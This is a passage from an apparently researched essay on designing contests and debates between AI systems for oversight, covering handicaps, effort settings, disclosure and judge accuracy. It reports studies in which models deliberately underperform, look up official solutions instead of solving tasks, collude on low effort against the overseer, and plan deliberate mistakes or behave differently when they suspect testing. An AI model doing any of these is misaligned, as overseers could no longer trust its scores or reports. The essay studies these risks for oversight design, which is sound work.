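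**Known costs.** In Clark and Kundu's model each unit of effort costs both sides 1, and in Deng and colleagues' model the costs differ but everyone knows them. If the costs differ, an overseer who calculates α from skill alone will get it wrong. For example, if system 1 gets four times as much out of each unit of effort but each unit costs it twice as much, then in a lottery contest it exerts half as much effort as its rival and wins two times in three. Setting α = 1/4 to cancel the skill gap would therefore overcorrect.

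An overseer who sets the handicap from observed results avoids this mistake without knowing either side's cost of effort, because the observed odds already reflect it. If she sees odds of two to one, she sets α = 1/2 and gets both an even contest and the most total effort.

The designer needs to keep some penalty on effort. Without one, a system would use its whole budget whatever the handicap and whatever she told it about its rival.

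## Whether AI systems choose their effort

Premise 2 of the contest-design argument is that each system chooses how much effort to make and gives something up by making more. But a language model gives up nothing by using more computation, and the person running it largely sets the amount. Training can still teach a system to use computation as though it gave something up, and the people who build the systems do choose how much to spend and pay for it.

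### Who sets the effort and who pays

Whoever runs a language model pays its provider for every token it generates, including reasoning tokens. Anthropic describes the effort setting on its Claude models as a way for users to control how many tokens Claude uses. An overseer who runs both systems in a debate therefore pays for the effort of both sides. She can get more effort by changing a setting, so she doesn't need an even contest to motivate either side.

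According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think at all, whatever the effort level, and tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. In a long debate, a system's later turns may therefore get less reasoning than its opening, regardless of who is winning.

An overseer can also create a gap by accident if she leaves the effort setting blank. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use medium effort by default, while the documentation for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives high as their default. If she set a GPT-5.6 model against Claude Fable 5 at these defaults, she could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in capability.

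Spending can differ even at the same effort level. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of 30 competition mathematics problems with effort set to high, and did the same with the setting left out, which should be equivalent. Calls with the explicit setting cost 8.0 cents on average and gave 139 correct answers out of 150, compared with 7.0 cents and 137 correct answers for the default. Moon didn't randomise the order of the calls, so the difference may have another cause. Costs varied much more from call to call. With the explicit setting, the median was about 4 cents and the highest was 59 cents.

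### What a higher setting buys

Researchers disagree about how the effort setting works. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six kinds of reasoning problem at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the models used about as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low. The setting made more difference on longer problems, but still much less than the type of problem did. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that the models learned during training how much reasoning to use on each problem.

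At every setting, the models' average reasoning length on the six tasks had a correlation of about 0.89 with how long people took over them. The models reasoned longer on harder problems, whereas a contestant subject to the discouragement effect puts in less effort when its chances are poor. The problems came with no rival or prize, so this doesn't rule out a discouragement effect, but it suggests that a model's reasoning length depends more on difficulty than on the prospect of reward.

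Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found much larger effects in a study of eight newer models on four benchmarks, two of which involve long, multi-step tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not have improved the result, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made 28 calls per task instead of 15. Sun and colleagues saw effort as more like a multiplier on computation than a ceiling.

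The two studies covered different models and tasks, and developers implement the setting in different ways, so both descriptions may be right. Under either description, the model does not weigh the benefit of extra computation against the resources it uses.

Sun and colleagues also tested this more directly by asking models to choose their own effort level after reading a task description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start every task at the lowest level and move to the highest only if an external check showed that the first attempt had failed. For GPT-5.6-sol on a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, this rule raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest level. An overseer with an exact checker could use the same rule in a contest, but a debate usually has no such checker.

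Evening up a contest by raising the weaker side's effort may also take many more tokens. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found in *The Reasoning Tax* that moving GPT-5.5 from its high to its extra-high effort setting raised its score on a graduate-level science test by 0.3 percentage points. Their figures imply that this took about 70% more tokens. In the lottery model, a side's score rises in proportion to its effort, so the weaker side of a four-to-one contest could catch up by using four times as much effort. If its score rose as slowly as GPT-5.5's did, it might never catch up.

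Higher effort can also change what a system does. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official solution in the project's history on 16% of the software repair tasks at the low setting and on 75% at the extra-high setting. An overseer who counted tokens would have recorded this searching as effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the system's success rate at extra-high fell from 77% to 59%.

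### Promised pay

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether promising language models money changes how well they perform. Their main concern was that participants in online experiments might hand their work to a chatbot. They used eight tasks that experimental economists use to measure how hard people work, including a version of the Sudoku puzzles from Calsamiglia and colleagues' tournament for schoolchildren.

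The study covered 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received an image of each task with written instructions and attempted the task 20 times under each of five prompts. Only an exactly correct answer counted. Models with an adjustable effort setting ran at the high setting. Each attempt could use at most 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, and 120 seconds, and counted as wrong if it went over either limit.

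One prompt was neutral. Two of the other four promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and two said there was no pay. One prompt in each pair also told the model that it was a human participant in a research experiment. The table gives average accuracy across the 23 models for the three prompts without the human role.

| Task | Neutral prompt | Told there is no pay | Promised $0.50 per correct answer |
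|---|---|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Find two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Decode digits into letters | 94.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| Read distorted text | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| Copy a string of symbols | 37.0% | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| Count the zeros in a table | 27.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
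| Solve a 6×6 Sudoku | 25.0% | 19.8% | 23.9% |
| **All tasks** | **68.5%** | **68.1%** | **68.6%** |

With the human role, average accuracy was 68.6% whether or not the prompt promised pay. The models gave 3,680 answers under each prompt, enough to rule out an average gain from pay of more than about three percentage points. The largest change in the table, a four-point gain on Sudoku, became a two-point loss with the human role. Belotti and colleagues checked whether some models had improved while others got worse. For most combinations of model and task, accuracy changed by no more than two answers in 20, and no model improved consistently.

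This is good evidence that a sentence promising money does not make these models more accurate on these tasks, but weaker evidence that they cannot adjust their effort. Four of the tasks were so easy that accuracy could hardly rise. On the hard ones, the cap of 2,048 tokens may have prevented improvement. Under the neutral prompt, seven of the ten OpenAI models never counted the zeros correctly, and a model that needs more tokens than the cap allows to count them can't respond to an incentive by thinking for longer. Belotti and colleagues attribute the poor counting to a known weakness of language models, which may also be right.

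The experiment compared accuracy across the prompts but not token use, so it would have missed extra reasoning that didn't change the answers. A model also can't receive the promised $0.50, so ignoring the offer is weak evidence of how it would respond to a reward it could get. No model faced a rival, so the experiment did not test the discouragement effect.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models "have no effort margin to adjust" and always exert their maximum effort. That goes beyond their results. Token use varies a good deal with the effort setting, and other experiments show that changing the wording can improve a model's work.

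### Appeals and prizes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used writing tasks, which leave more room for improvement. They asked seven models to repeatedly choose between two outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and built a ranking of the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the models' stated preferences were consistent.

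The researchers then told each model that it was in a competition, and that if judges picked its work as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking of outcomes, and in the other from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Three language models compared the work from the two versions without knowing which outcome was at stake.

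In a lottery contest, effort rises in proportion to the value of the prize, so the version with the preferred outcome should have won clearly. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger differences in preference nor letting the models reason before writing essays changed this.

The models could have done better, since a plain appeal to do well improved their work. Judges preferred the version written after such an appeal 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped less, with a win rate of 61.2%. Asking for more effort worked where offering a prize didn't, which counts against premise 2 but gives an overseer a simple alternative to it. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available.

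*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports that promising models a reward affected which tasks they chose but didn't consistently improve their work on them. The study gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 1,300 tasks with different opening sentences. When choosing between two tasks, the models picked the one with a promised $1,000 reward 81% of the time, compared with 50% when neither offered a reward. A threat of losing money did make their answers longer.

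Discouraging words had a more reliable effect. One opening told the models that the task was probably too hard for them and that there was no point in trying. Their answers became shorter and worse, and another model rated their effort lower. This resembles the discouragement effect, but the opening also comes close to an instruction not to try, so the models may have been following it.

The contest models also omit some responses unrelated to the cost of effort. A system may deliberately hold back when a poor score benefits it. Zhou and Ackerman found a possible case in which success would have funded a harmful cause. Excluding outright refusals, the model's work for that cause beat its work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, and 29.9% of the time for grant abstracts. An overseer who took such a result at face value would underestimate the system and might give it a favourable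 handicap. An overmatched system may also break the rules instead of trying less, and its wins would then make it look stronger than it is.

### Training as a substitute for choice

A system can act as if it weighs token use against its chance of winning, even if it makes no such calculation during a contest. Suppose its training reward is the chance of winning minus a penalty proportional to the tokens it uses, and 40,000 tokens would cancel the full value of winning. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that receives more reward. If an extra 1,000 tokens raise the chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points, longer reasoning becomes more common. If they raise it by less, reasoning gets shorter. Token use settles where the gain from extra tokens equals the penalty for them, which is the condition that determined effort in "Handicaps and head starts".

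Under the lottery formula, two evenly matched systems would each learn to use about 10,000 tokens. If one were four times as strong and there were no handicap, each would learn to use about 6,400. Their learned behavior would then show the discouragement effect, although neither system had ever decided how much effort to make.

Some developers already penalize token use in training. Sun and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a penalty for every token and an effort value that can vary continuously. Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 only when it exceeded a token budget for a problem. A system trained with such a budget has no reason to save tokens below the limit when its chances are poor, so a handicap would probably not change its token use much.

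In the Google DeepMind debates, the critic's messages grew until a word-limit penalty kept them short. This is evidence that competitive training can change how much a system produces, as the system adjusts to rewards over many updates. It doesn't show that the critic would write more or less against a stronger opponent.

An overseer who relies on training has to apply the handicap while the systems are learning. If she announces α = 1/4 only on the day of the contest, a system will probably use as much effort as it learned to use without a handicap. The system must also train against opponents of different strengths and have some way to tell them apart, or it will learn to use the same effort against all of them. It learns little from an opponent that always wins or always loses, as "Red-teaming and adversarial training, where the aim is to find and fix failures" explains.

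### A debate that did not learn

Contest theory describes an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing what it does, but training may not reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two models to reach the equilibrium of a form of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025.

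In this debate, one system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. A second system, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. This is meant to stop a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that nobody can check. In theory, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, while a dishonest one facing an accurate estimator earns a negative reward.

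Guan and Hou used questions about long reading passages. Both players started as the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and trained separately. Stronger models checked the final claims by majority vote. The estimator trained in each of up to 100 rounds to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the checkers' verdicts. The prover trained every fifth round by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

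The estimator didn't improve reliably, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and nearly all of the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

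Guan and Hou's measurements mostly show a prover that didn't learn, although their abstract describes agents that settled on strategies exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. The prover received at most 20 updates in the main experiment, the models were small, and the checkers' verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou say that the result doesn't refute the theory, and they suggest training the estimator alone first and using claims that a program can check. The experiment still shows a risk in calculating a handicap from an equilibrium, because the systems may never have learned to play it. It didn't measure effort, so it provides no evidence about whether a charge for tokens would work.

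### The people who build the entrants

Premise 2 fits the people and firms behind the systems much better. They spend their own time, pay for computation, and can choose to stop or not to enter at all. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a competition that offered $7,500 in prizes for drawing out what AI systems can do. Teams entered AI agents in two hacking contests, in which competitors solve security puzzles to find a hidden string.

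The entrants chose very different amounts of effort. One team put about 500 developer-hours into its agent, while another contestant spent 17. In the first contest, both agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, but the team's agent was faster, so it finished 20th among 403 registered teams and the contestant's finished 33rd. Even if the team had been certain of winning the whole $7,500, it would have earned $15 an hour, so it probably had other reasons to enter, such as publicity.

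Petrov and Volkov had expected publicity to attract startups that build hacking agents, but none of the nine they invited took part. They suggest that these firms already had customers or other ways to prove themselves. One startup they hadn't invited did enter.

The builders' effort also changes the capability gap. Petrov and Volkov cite an early evaluation that reported GPT-4o solving up to 40% of a set of hacking puzzles. Another team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the software around it. If each puzzle counts as an opponent, that improvement is worth about 500 Elo points. The gap an overseer measures between two systems therefore depends partly on how hard their builders have worked.

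When outside teams supply the attackers or debaters, a handicap or an announcement about the gap could affect how hard they work. The contest-design argument then applies to the teams, and the overseer should consider the teams' costs when setting the prize and the rules. Petrov and Volkov did not vary the prize or the strength of the competition, so their results don't show how much more work a larger prize or a closer contest would have produced.

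## Whether AI systems act on what they are told about a rival

Premise 3 of the contest-design argument is that each system responds sensibly to what the overseer tells it about its rival. If this holds, the lottery contest predicts that a system in the training example from "Whether AI systems choose their effort" will use about 10,000 tokens if the overseer says the match is even, and about 6,400 if she says its rival is four times as strong. If she says nothing and the system thinks the two cases equally likely, it should use about 8,500.

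The closest experiments told models how a rival plays, not how strong it is, and measured winnings instead of effort. They still help show whether models use information about a rival and whether their choices resemble those in the theory. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether a system believes the overseer.

### Using the information

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use information about an opponent, using a generator of two-player betting games with hidden cards. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised their solutions. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games as programs. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B then played against these programs twice on the same deals, once with the opponent's program and a plain-language description of it in the rulebook, and once without.

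Seeing the program raised winnings by 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). That is about equal to the lead of the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, over the average of the twelve models in the main tournament. For five of the games, the researchers could also calculate the best and worst possible replies to each program, and scored the models' play from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

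| Model | Gain from seeing the program (chips per game) | 95% interval | Score without the program | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 | 0.27 to 1.53 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | −0.23 to 2.08 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | −0.55 to 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error. The two stronger models improved from decent replies to nearly perfect ones. Llama, the weakest model in the tournament, didn't improve on the solved games, which suggests that a system can be too weak to use what the overseer tells it. But the intervals are too wide to confirm this, and across all 20 games Shadarevian and colleagues found no reliable difference between the gains of strong and weak models.

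Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) did find a difference in *RevengeBench*. Their opponents were also fixed programs, this time for games such as steering a snake or commanding a team of robots. A challenger model had five rounds to write and revise a program to beat its target, and saw the results after each round. Some challengers knew only the rules, while others also had the target's code or an imperfect copy that a model had reconstructed by watching the target play.

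All five challenger models won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstructed copy and least often with only the rules. The advantage of having the true code faded for GPT-5 and its smaller version as they learned from the results of earlier rounds. It persisted for weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, because they barely improved without the true code.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that each model gained most against the targets it did worst against without help, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.81 for the true code. Part of this is arithmetic, because the gain is the informed win rate minus the uninformed one. An unluckily low uninformed rate produces a large gain by itself, and a model that already wins nearly every game has little room to improve. The pattern over the five rounds is better evidence, although the paper doesn't give confidence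 intervals for the sizes of the gains.

The two experiments are compatible. Each match in *GENSTRAT* was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so a strong model had no chance to learn its opponent's strategy. Over several rounds, a strong model can learn much of what the overseer might have told it. An overseer who tells each side the other's strategy in a repeated contest will therefore probably help the weaker side more, which makes disclosure a kind of handicap.

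Neither experiment disclosed the rival's strength. A system can use a rival's strategy to choose its next move, but a rating mainly helps it estimate its chance of winning. A rating could still affect play, as one of the *GENSTRAT* games illustrates. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy for a three-card game, which includes frequent bluffs with the lowest card. Llama called every bluff, Astra lost six chips each time, and Astra did worse than the average model on a game it had solved correctly. If the overseer had said that the opponent was weak, Astra might have stopped assuming equilibrium play. But it wouldn't have known whether the opponent called too often, in which case it should bluff less, or folded too often, in which case it should bluff more.

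### Being told and finding out

Models are much better at using information about an opponent than at working it out for themselves. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which each player picks one of two actions. The seeker wins if the actions match; otherwise the hider wins. The models played against algorithms that form explicit beliefs about the other player's next move, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent expected.

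Researchers gave GPT-5.4 the history of a match and asked it to predict the opponent's next move and choose a reply. When GPT-5.4 relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, it picked the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers told it the opponent's actual belief, it picked the best reply in 96.3%. In a separate, larger set of matches, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than guessing 50% every time.

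The supplied belief nearly gives away the answer, because an opponent that expects you to pick the first action will usually respond in an obvious way. The sample is also only 54 decisions from six matches. Still, the size of the difference suggests that an overseer can't count on the systems to discover what she leaves out, at least when the opponent is adapting to them.

Fixed opponents are easier to figure out. In the reconstruction part of *RevengeBench*, models watched a hidden program play, designed their own test opponents to draw out its habits, and wrote code to imitate it. The twelve models started from a simple program, and their final versions closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between its moves and the target's. Strong targets were about as easy to reconstruct as weak ones. The targets never changed or concealed anything, and the models could run code and experiments, which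 the hide-and-seek players could not. So an overseer who wants to hide one system's strategy from another should worry most about contests where one side can query a fixed opponent many times, as GPT-Red can query its defender.

### Responding as the theory predicts

A model may use information about a rival without responding as contest theory predicts. In two-player games with no side payments or shared interests, the strongest recent models play close to what the theory predicts. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their games exactly and had models play against the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. The five leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss in 99.1% of the decisions the researchers could score.

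These models can evidently do the kind of calculation in "Handicaps and head starts". But they were playing to win chips and lost none by thinking harder, so the result doesn't show that they would reduce their own computation when the odds turned against them.

Older models did worse in a game that has no such simple solution. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of a version in which candidates divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. In the largest, 207 human entries and 207 entries from 26 language models all played one another. People took all of the top ten places and won 4.63 states per match on average, compared with 4.37 for the models.

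The models' entries were more predictable than the human ones. About 27% of them fell into the category that Dagaev and colleagues associate with dividing the trips almost equally, compared with 7% of the human entries. An opponent can beat an equal split by giving up one state and adding a trip to each of the others. The average doesn't represent the best models well, because the pool included some very small ones. Entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 71% of the available points, while the winning human entry earned 86%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

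The human entrants' behavior also gives some reason to doubt premise 3. They knew that the first tournament was for people only and that the others included language models, and they could submit a different entry to each. Yet their strategies hardly changed. The share who concentrated their trips on five states was 55% in the first tournament, 50% in the second and 48% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their choices on the rules of the game and paid little attention to their opponents' identity.

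Blotto resembles an all-pay auction on each battlefield, except that players gain nothing by holding troops back. They decide only where to put their effort, not how much to make, so the game can't be used to test for a discouragement effect.

### Fairness and collusion

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the lottery contest. Two copies of Gemini Pro bid for a resource worth 2. Each received a share equal to its bid divided by the total of both bids, and paid its full bid regardless of its share. A lottery contest uses the same formula to set each side's chance of winning the whole prize. In equilibrium, each side bids 0.5 and makes a net gain of 0.5.

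When the researchers instructed each copy to maximise its profit in the current round only, both settled at the equilibrium. The researchers then tried a ten-round version with a prompt explaining that if both sides cut their bids in proportion, their shares stay the same and both keep more. The bids fell quickly. In one run, one copy dropped to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, and the first copy calculated that if they both bid 0.1, each would keep 0.9.

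If both sides bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, total effort falls by 80%, a far bigger loss than any gain from disclosure in the worked examples of "Disclosing the gap". Only one side can win the prize, but both benefit if they can compete for it with less effort. Two systems that meet repeatedly and are penalized for effort therefore have a reason to collude against the overseer. However, the prompt recommended low bids and explained how to signal cooperation and punish a rival that took advantage, so the experiment shows that models can coordinate on low effort once somebody suggests it. When Yao and colleagues gave the agents a longer horizon without this advice, the agents tended to change their actions very slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones.

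The researchers also varied the gap between the two sides in a game where firms choose how much to produce. When one side had only a slight advantage, both produced about the same amount, although in theory they should not have. When the gap was large, each side switched abruptly to the choice that was best for itself. Yao and colleagues attribute the equal output to a concern for fairness in the models' written reasoning. If the same thing happened in a contest, telling systems about the gap would have no effect when it was small but could change their behaviour suddenly when it was large.

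When the agents didn't know how much their rivals valued the outcome, they assumed the rivals were like themselves. This matters for whether to disclose, because economic models of silence assume instead that the uninformed side knows the true odds of facing a strong or a weak rival.

An overseer could get more effort by saying nothing about the capability gap. Suppose that s = 4 and there is no handicap. If each system assumes that its rival is its equal, each exerts the effort of an even match, 0.25. Total effort is then 0.50, compared with 0.32 under full disclosure. This matches what a fair handicap would produce, and the stronger system still wins 80% of the time. The advantage would last only until the systems learned from their results that they were unequal, and the evidence that systems assume their rivals are like themselves comes from one family of models in games with few players.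 The overseer can easily check for this assumption by asking each system to estimate its chance of winning before she tells it anything.

Some evidence suggests that models don't revise their assumptions much during a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had small models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a game where four players choose how much to put in a shared pot. People usually start by giving about half of their money and then give less as they see others hold back, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models were more cooperative when the game had no fixed end, yet when the end was known, they still contributed in the last round, when there was nothing left to gain from cooperating. Gemini Pro became selfish in the last round of the production game, so this may be a limitation of small and older models.

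### Human or AI opponents

An overseer may also disclose what kind of opponent a system faces. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied language models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. They varied the size of the sum and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. The models differed, but each model's choices were predictable from the stakes and the type of opponent.

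Some models offered surprisingly large shares. The reason they gave was the risk that the other player would reject a smaller offer, rather than generosity. A label such as "human" or "AI" can therefore give a model information about how its rival will behave. An overseer who mentions in passing that a debater's opponent is a person, or an older model, may disclose more than she intends.

None of this compares models with people in the contests that the theory describes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that set language models beside human subjects in strategic games. The models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. It found no published comparison in lottery contests or all-pay auctions. The bidding experiment with Gemini Pro doesn't provide one, because it had no human participants and included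 advice on how to play.

The missing comparison would test Teo's explanation, which is that models reproduce textbook solutions for games that appear often in their training text, while people depart from these solutions in systematic ways. If this is right, a model should play a standard lottery contest close to its equilibrium and respond to disclosure roughly as the formulas predict. It should be less predictable once the overseer adds an unfamiliar handicap or scoring rule, so the overseer would have good reason to describe the contest in standard terms.

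### Believing the overseer

A system can understand what the overseer tells it and still not believe it. The experiments on disclosed strategies don't show how far the models trusted the information, because neither experiment gave them seriously misleading information. *GENSTRAT* disclosed only the opponents' real programs, and the imperfect copies in *RevengeBench* were of the targets that models had reconstructed most faithfully. In the hide-and-seek study, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 true beliefs in some tests and, in others, beliefs shuffled so that they no longer matched the situation. In a game where each round is worth plus or minus 1, the model's average loss per decision was 0.30 lower with the true beliefs than with the shuffled ones, but only 0.19 lower than when it used its own estimates. The false information therefore seems to have left the model about 0.11 worse off than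 no information, as one would expect if it took the information at face value.

More capable systems may be less likely to believe what they are told. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when an AI system can tell that it is being tested. They compare this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. In one test they cite, Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. In its reasoning, it first planned some deliberate mistakes, then noted that the situation looked like a test of ethics, and it submitted the correct answers. The paper reported that models' scores on benchmarks of test awareness were not yet impressive, but expected them to rise steadily.

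In their simplest game, an evaluator tests one copy of a system and releases a second copy if the first one behaves. A badly motivated system gets 1 if it misbehaves after release, and 0 if the evaluator never releases it. If it can tell the test from real use, it behaves in the test, misbehaves afterwards and gets 1 every time. If it can't tell them apart, it has to misbehave with the same probability p in both. It then gets 1 only if it behaves in the test and misbehaves after release, which happens with probability p(1 − p), at most 1/4.

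Running many tests doesn't remove the problem. Kovařík and colleagues consider releasing a system only if it passes all of 1,000 tests. A system that misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever the situation, has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. A strategic system that couldn't recognise the tests would misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks and pass about 37% of the time, while one that could recognise them would always pass.

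Disclosure is also less effective when a system suspects it is being tested. The system then has reason to doubt that the rival's rating is real, or that winning will bring the reward the overseer has promised. It may also hold back to earn an easier handicap, whatever it hears about its rival. Finally, the overseer gets the most effort when both sides think the match is even, and a system that understands this will expect her to say the match is even whether or not it is.

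In the lottery contest, this kind of doubt does measurable harm. Suppose s = 4, and the overseer sets α = 1/4 and announces that the contest is now even. The stronger system believes her and exerts effort of 0.25. The weaker system expects this level of effort but isn't sure the handicap is real.

| Weaker system's belief that the handicap is real | Weaker system's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
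| 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

A system that thinks the announcement is as likely to be true as false still supplies three-quarters of the effort. Complete disbelief is worse than having no handicap, which would give a total of 0.32, because the weaker system gives up while the stronger one keeps working as if the match were close. An overseer whose announcements won't be believed may therefore do better without either the handicap or the announcement.

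The most practical way for an overseer to build credibility is to train the systems over many contests and always show them accurate ratings, so that reinforcement learning rewards them for acting on the ratings. If she sometimes shows false ratings to see how the systems react, training will reward them for ignoring her. Kovařík and colleagues' analysis also implies that staged contests should look the same as real ones, with identically worded announcements, so that a system can't trust the announcements only in real contests. However, a system with good reason to think most contests are staged may discount the announcements in all of them.

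## Debate, where the aim is a true verdict

Premise 4 of the contest-design argument is that the overseer gets more of what she wants when the two sides make more effort. In a debate, she wants the judge to pick the right answer. But in the lottery contest, if both debaters double their effort, the judge is right exactly as often as before. Extra effort improves the verdict only if it helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the other one.

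### A worked example

Let t be the truth advantage, the factor by which the judge in effect multiplies the score of whichever side has the right answer. Work for the right answer counts double at t = 2 and half at t = 1/2, which makes the wrong answer easier to argue for. As before, system 1 is s times as skilled as system 2, and α is the handicap. System 1's overall advantage k is then αst when it has the right answer and αs/t when it has the wrong one. It wins with probability k/(1 + k), and total effort is 2k/(1 + k)².

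Suppose s = 4 and t = 2, the overseer assigns the sides by a coin flip, and both debaters know which side is right. Without a handicap, the judge is right in 8/9 of the debates where the stronger system argues the true side and in 1/3 of the others, or 61% overall. With α = 1/4, the judge is right 2/3 of the time in both cases. The table compares this situation with two others.

| Situation | Total effort, no handicap | Total effort, α = 1/4 | Right verdicts, no handicap | Right verdicts, α = 1/4 |
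|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip assigns sides, t = 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 61% | 67% |
| Coin flip assigns sides, t = 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 39% | 33% |
| Each side argues its own answer, stronger side right 65% of the time, t = 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 59% | 50% |

Equalising the debaters raises effort in every row but improves the verdict only in the top row. When a coin flip assigns the sides, accuracy is ½[αst/(αst + 1) + t/(t + αs)]. Making the debaters equal (αs = 1) maximises accuracy if t is above 1 but minimises it if t is below 1. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the truth has an advantage with her judge. If the debaters choose their own answers, she also needs to know how often the stronger one is right, because a handicap discards the information in that debater's choice.

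### Whether the truth has an advantage

She can measure t by having two copies of one model debate questions with known answers. If the judge is right in a fraction A of the debates, t is A/(1 − A). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't see. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, so t was about 3 with AI judges and 7 with human judges.

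The same experiment is the best evidence for premise 4 in debate. Debaters became more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing, which is a direct way to increase effort by using more computation. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the judge's accuracy rose with their persuasiveness, because they improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. A single adviser arguing alone is the extreme case of an unequal debate, and there the same added computation made the judge less accurate.

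This result depends on a tool that marked quotations from the story as genuine. The researchers expected that, without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit that answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which also covered questions with no hidden text, found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly.

Some kinds of effort help a debater whether it is right or wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The researchers gave the trick to the culprit's accuser as often as to the innocent suspect's. It moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, which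 in a close debate multiplies that side's odds of winning by about 1.4. The figure probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary trick, because the researchers kept only debates whose tricks had already swayed at least one AI judge.

The truth may have no advantage with a judge who has no idea of the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in one-to-one conversations with AI persuaders, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. Falsehoods did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Nobody rebutted the falsehoods in those conversations, so a debate could still give the truth an advantage.

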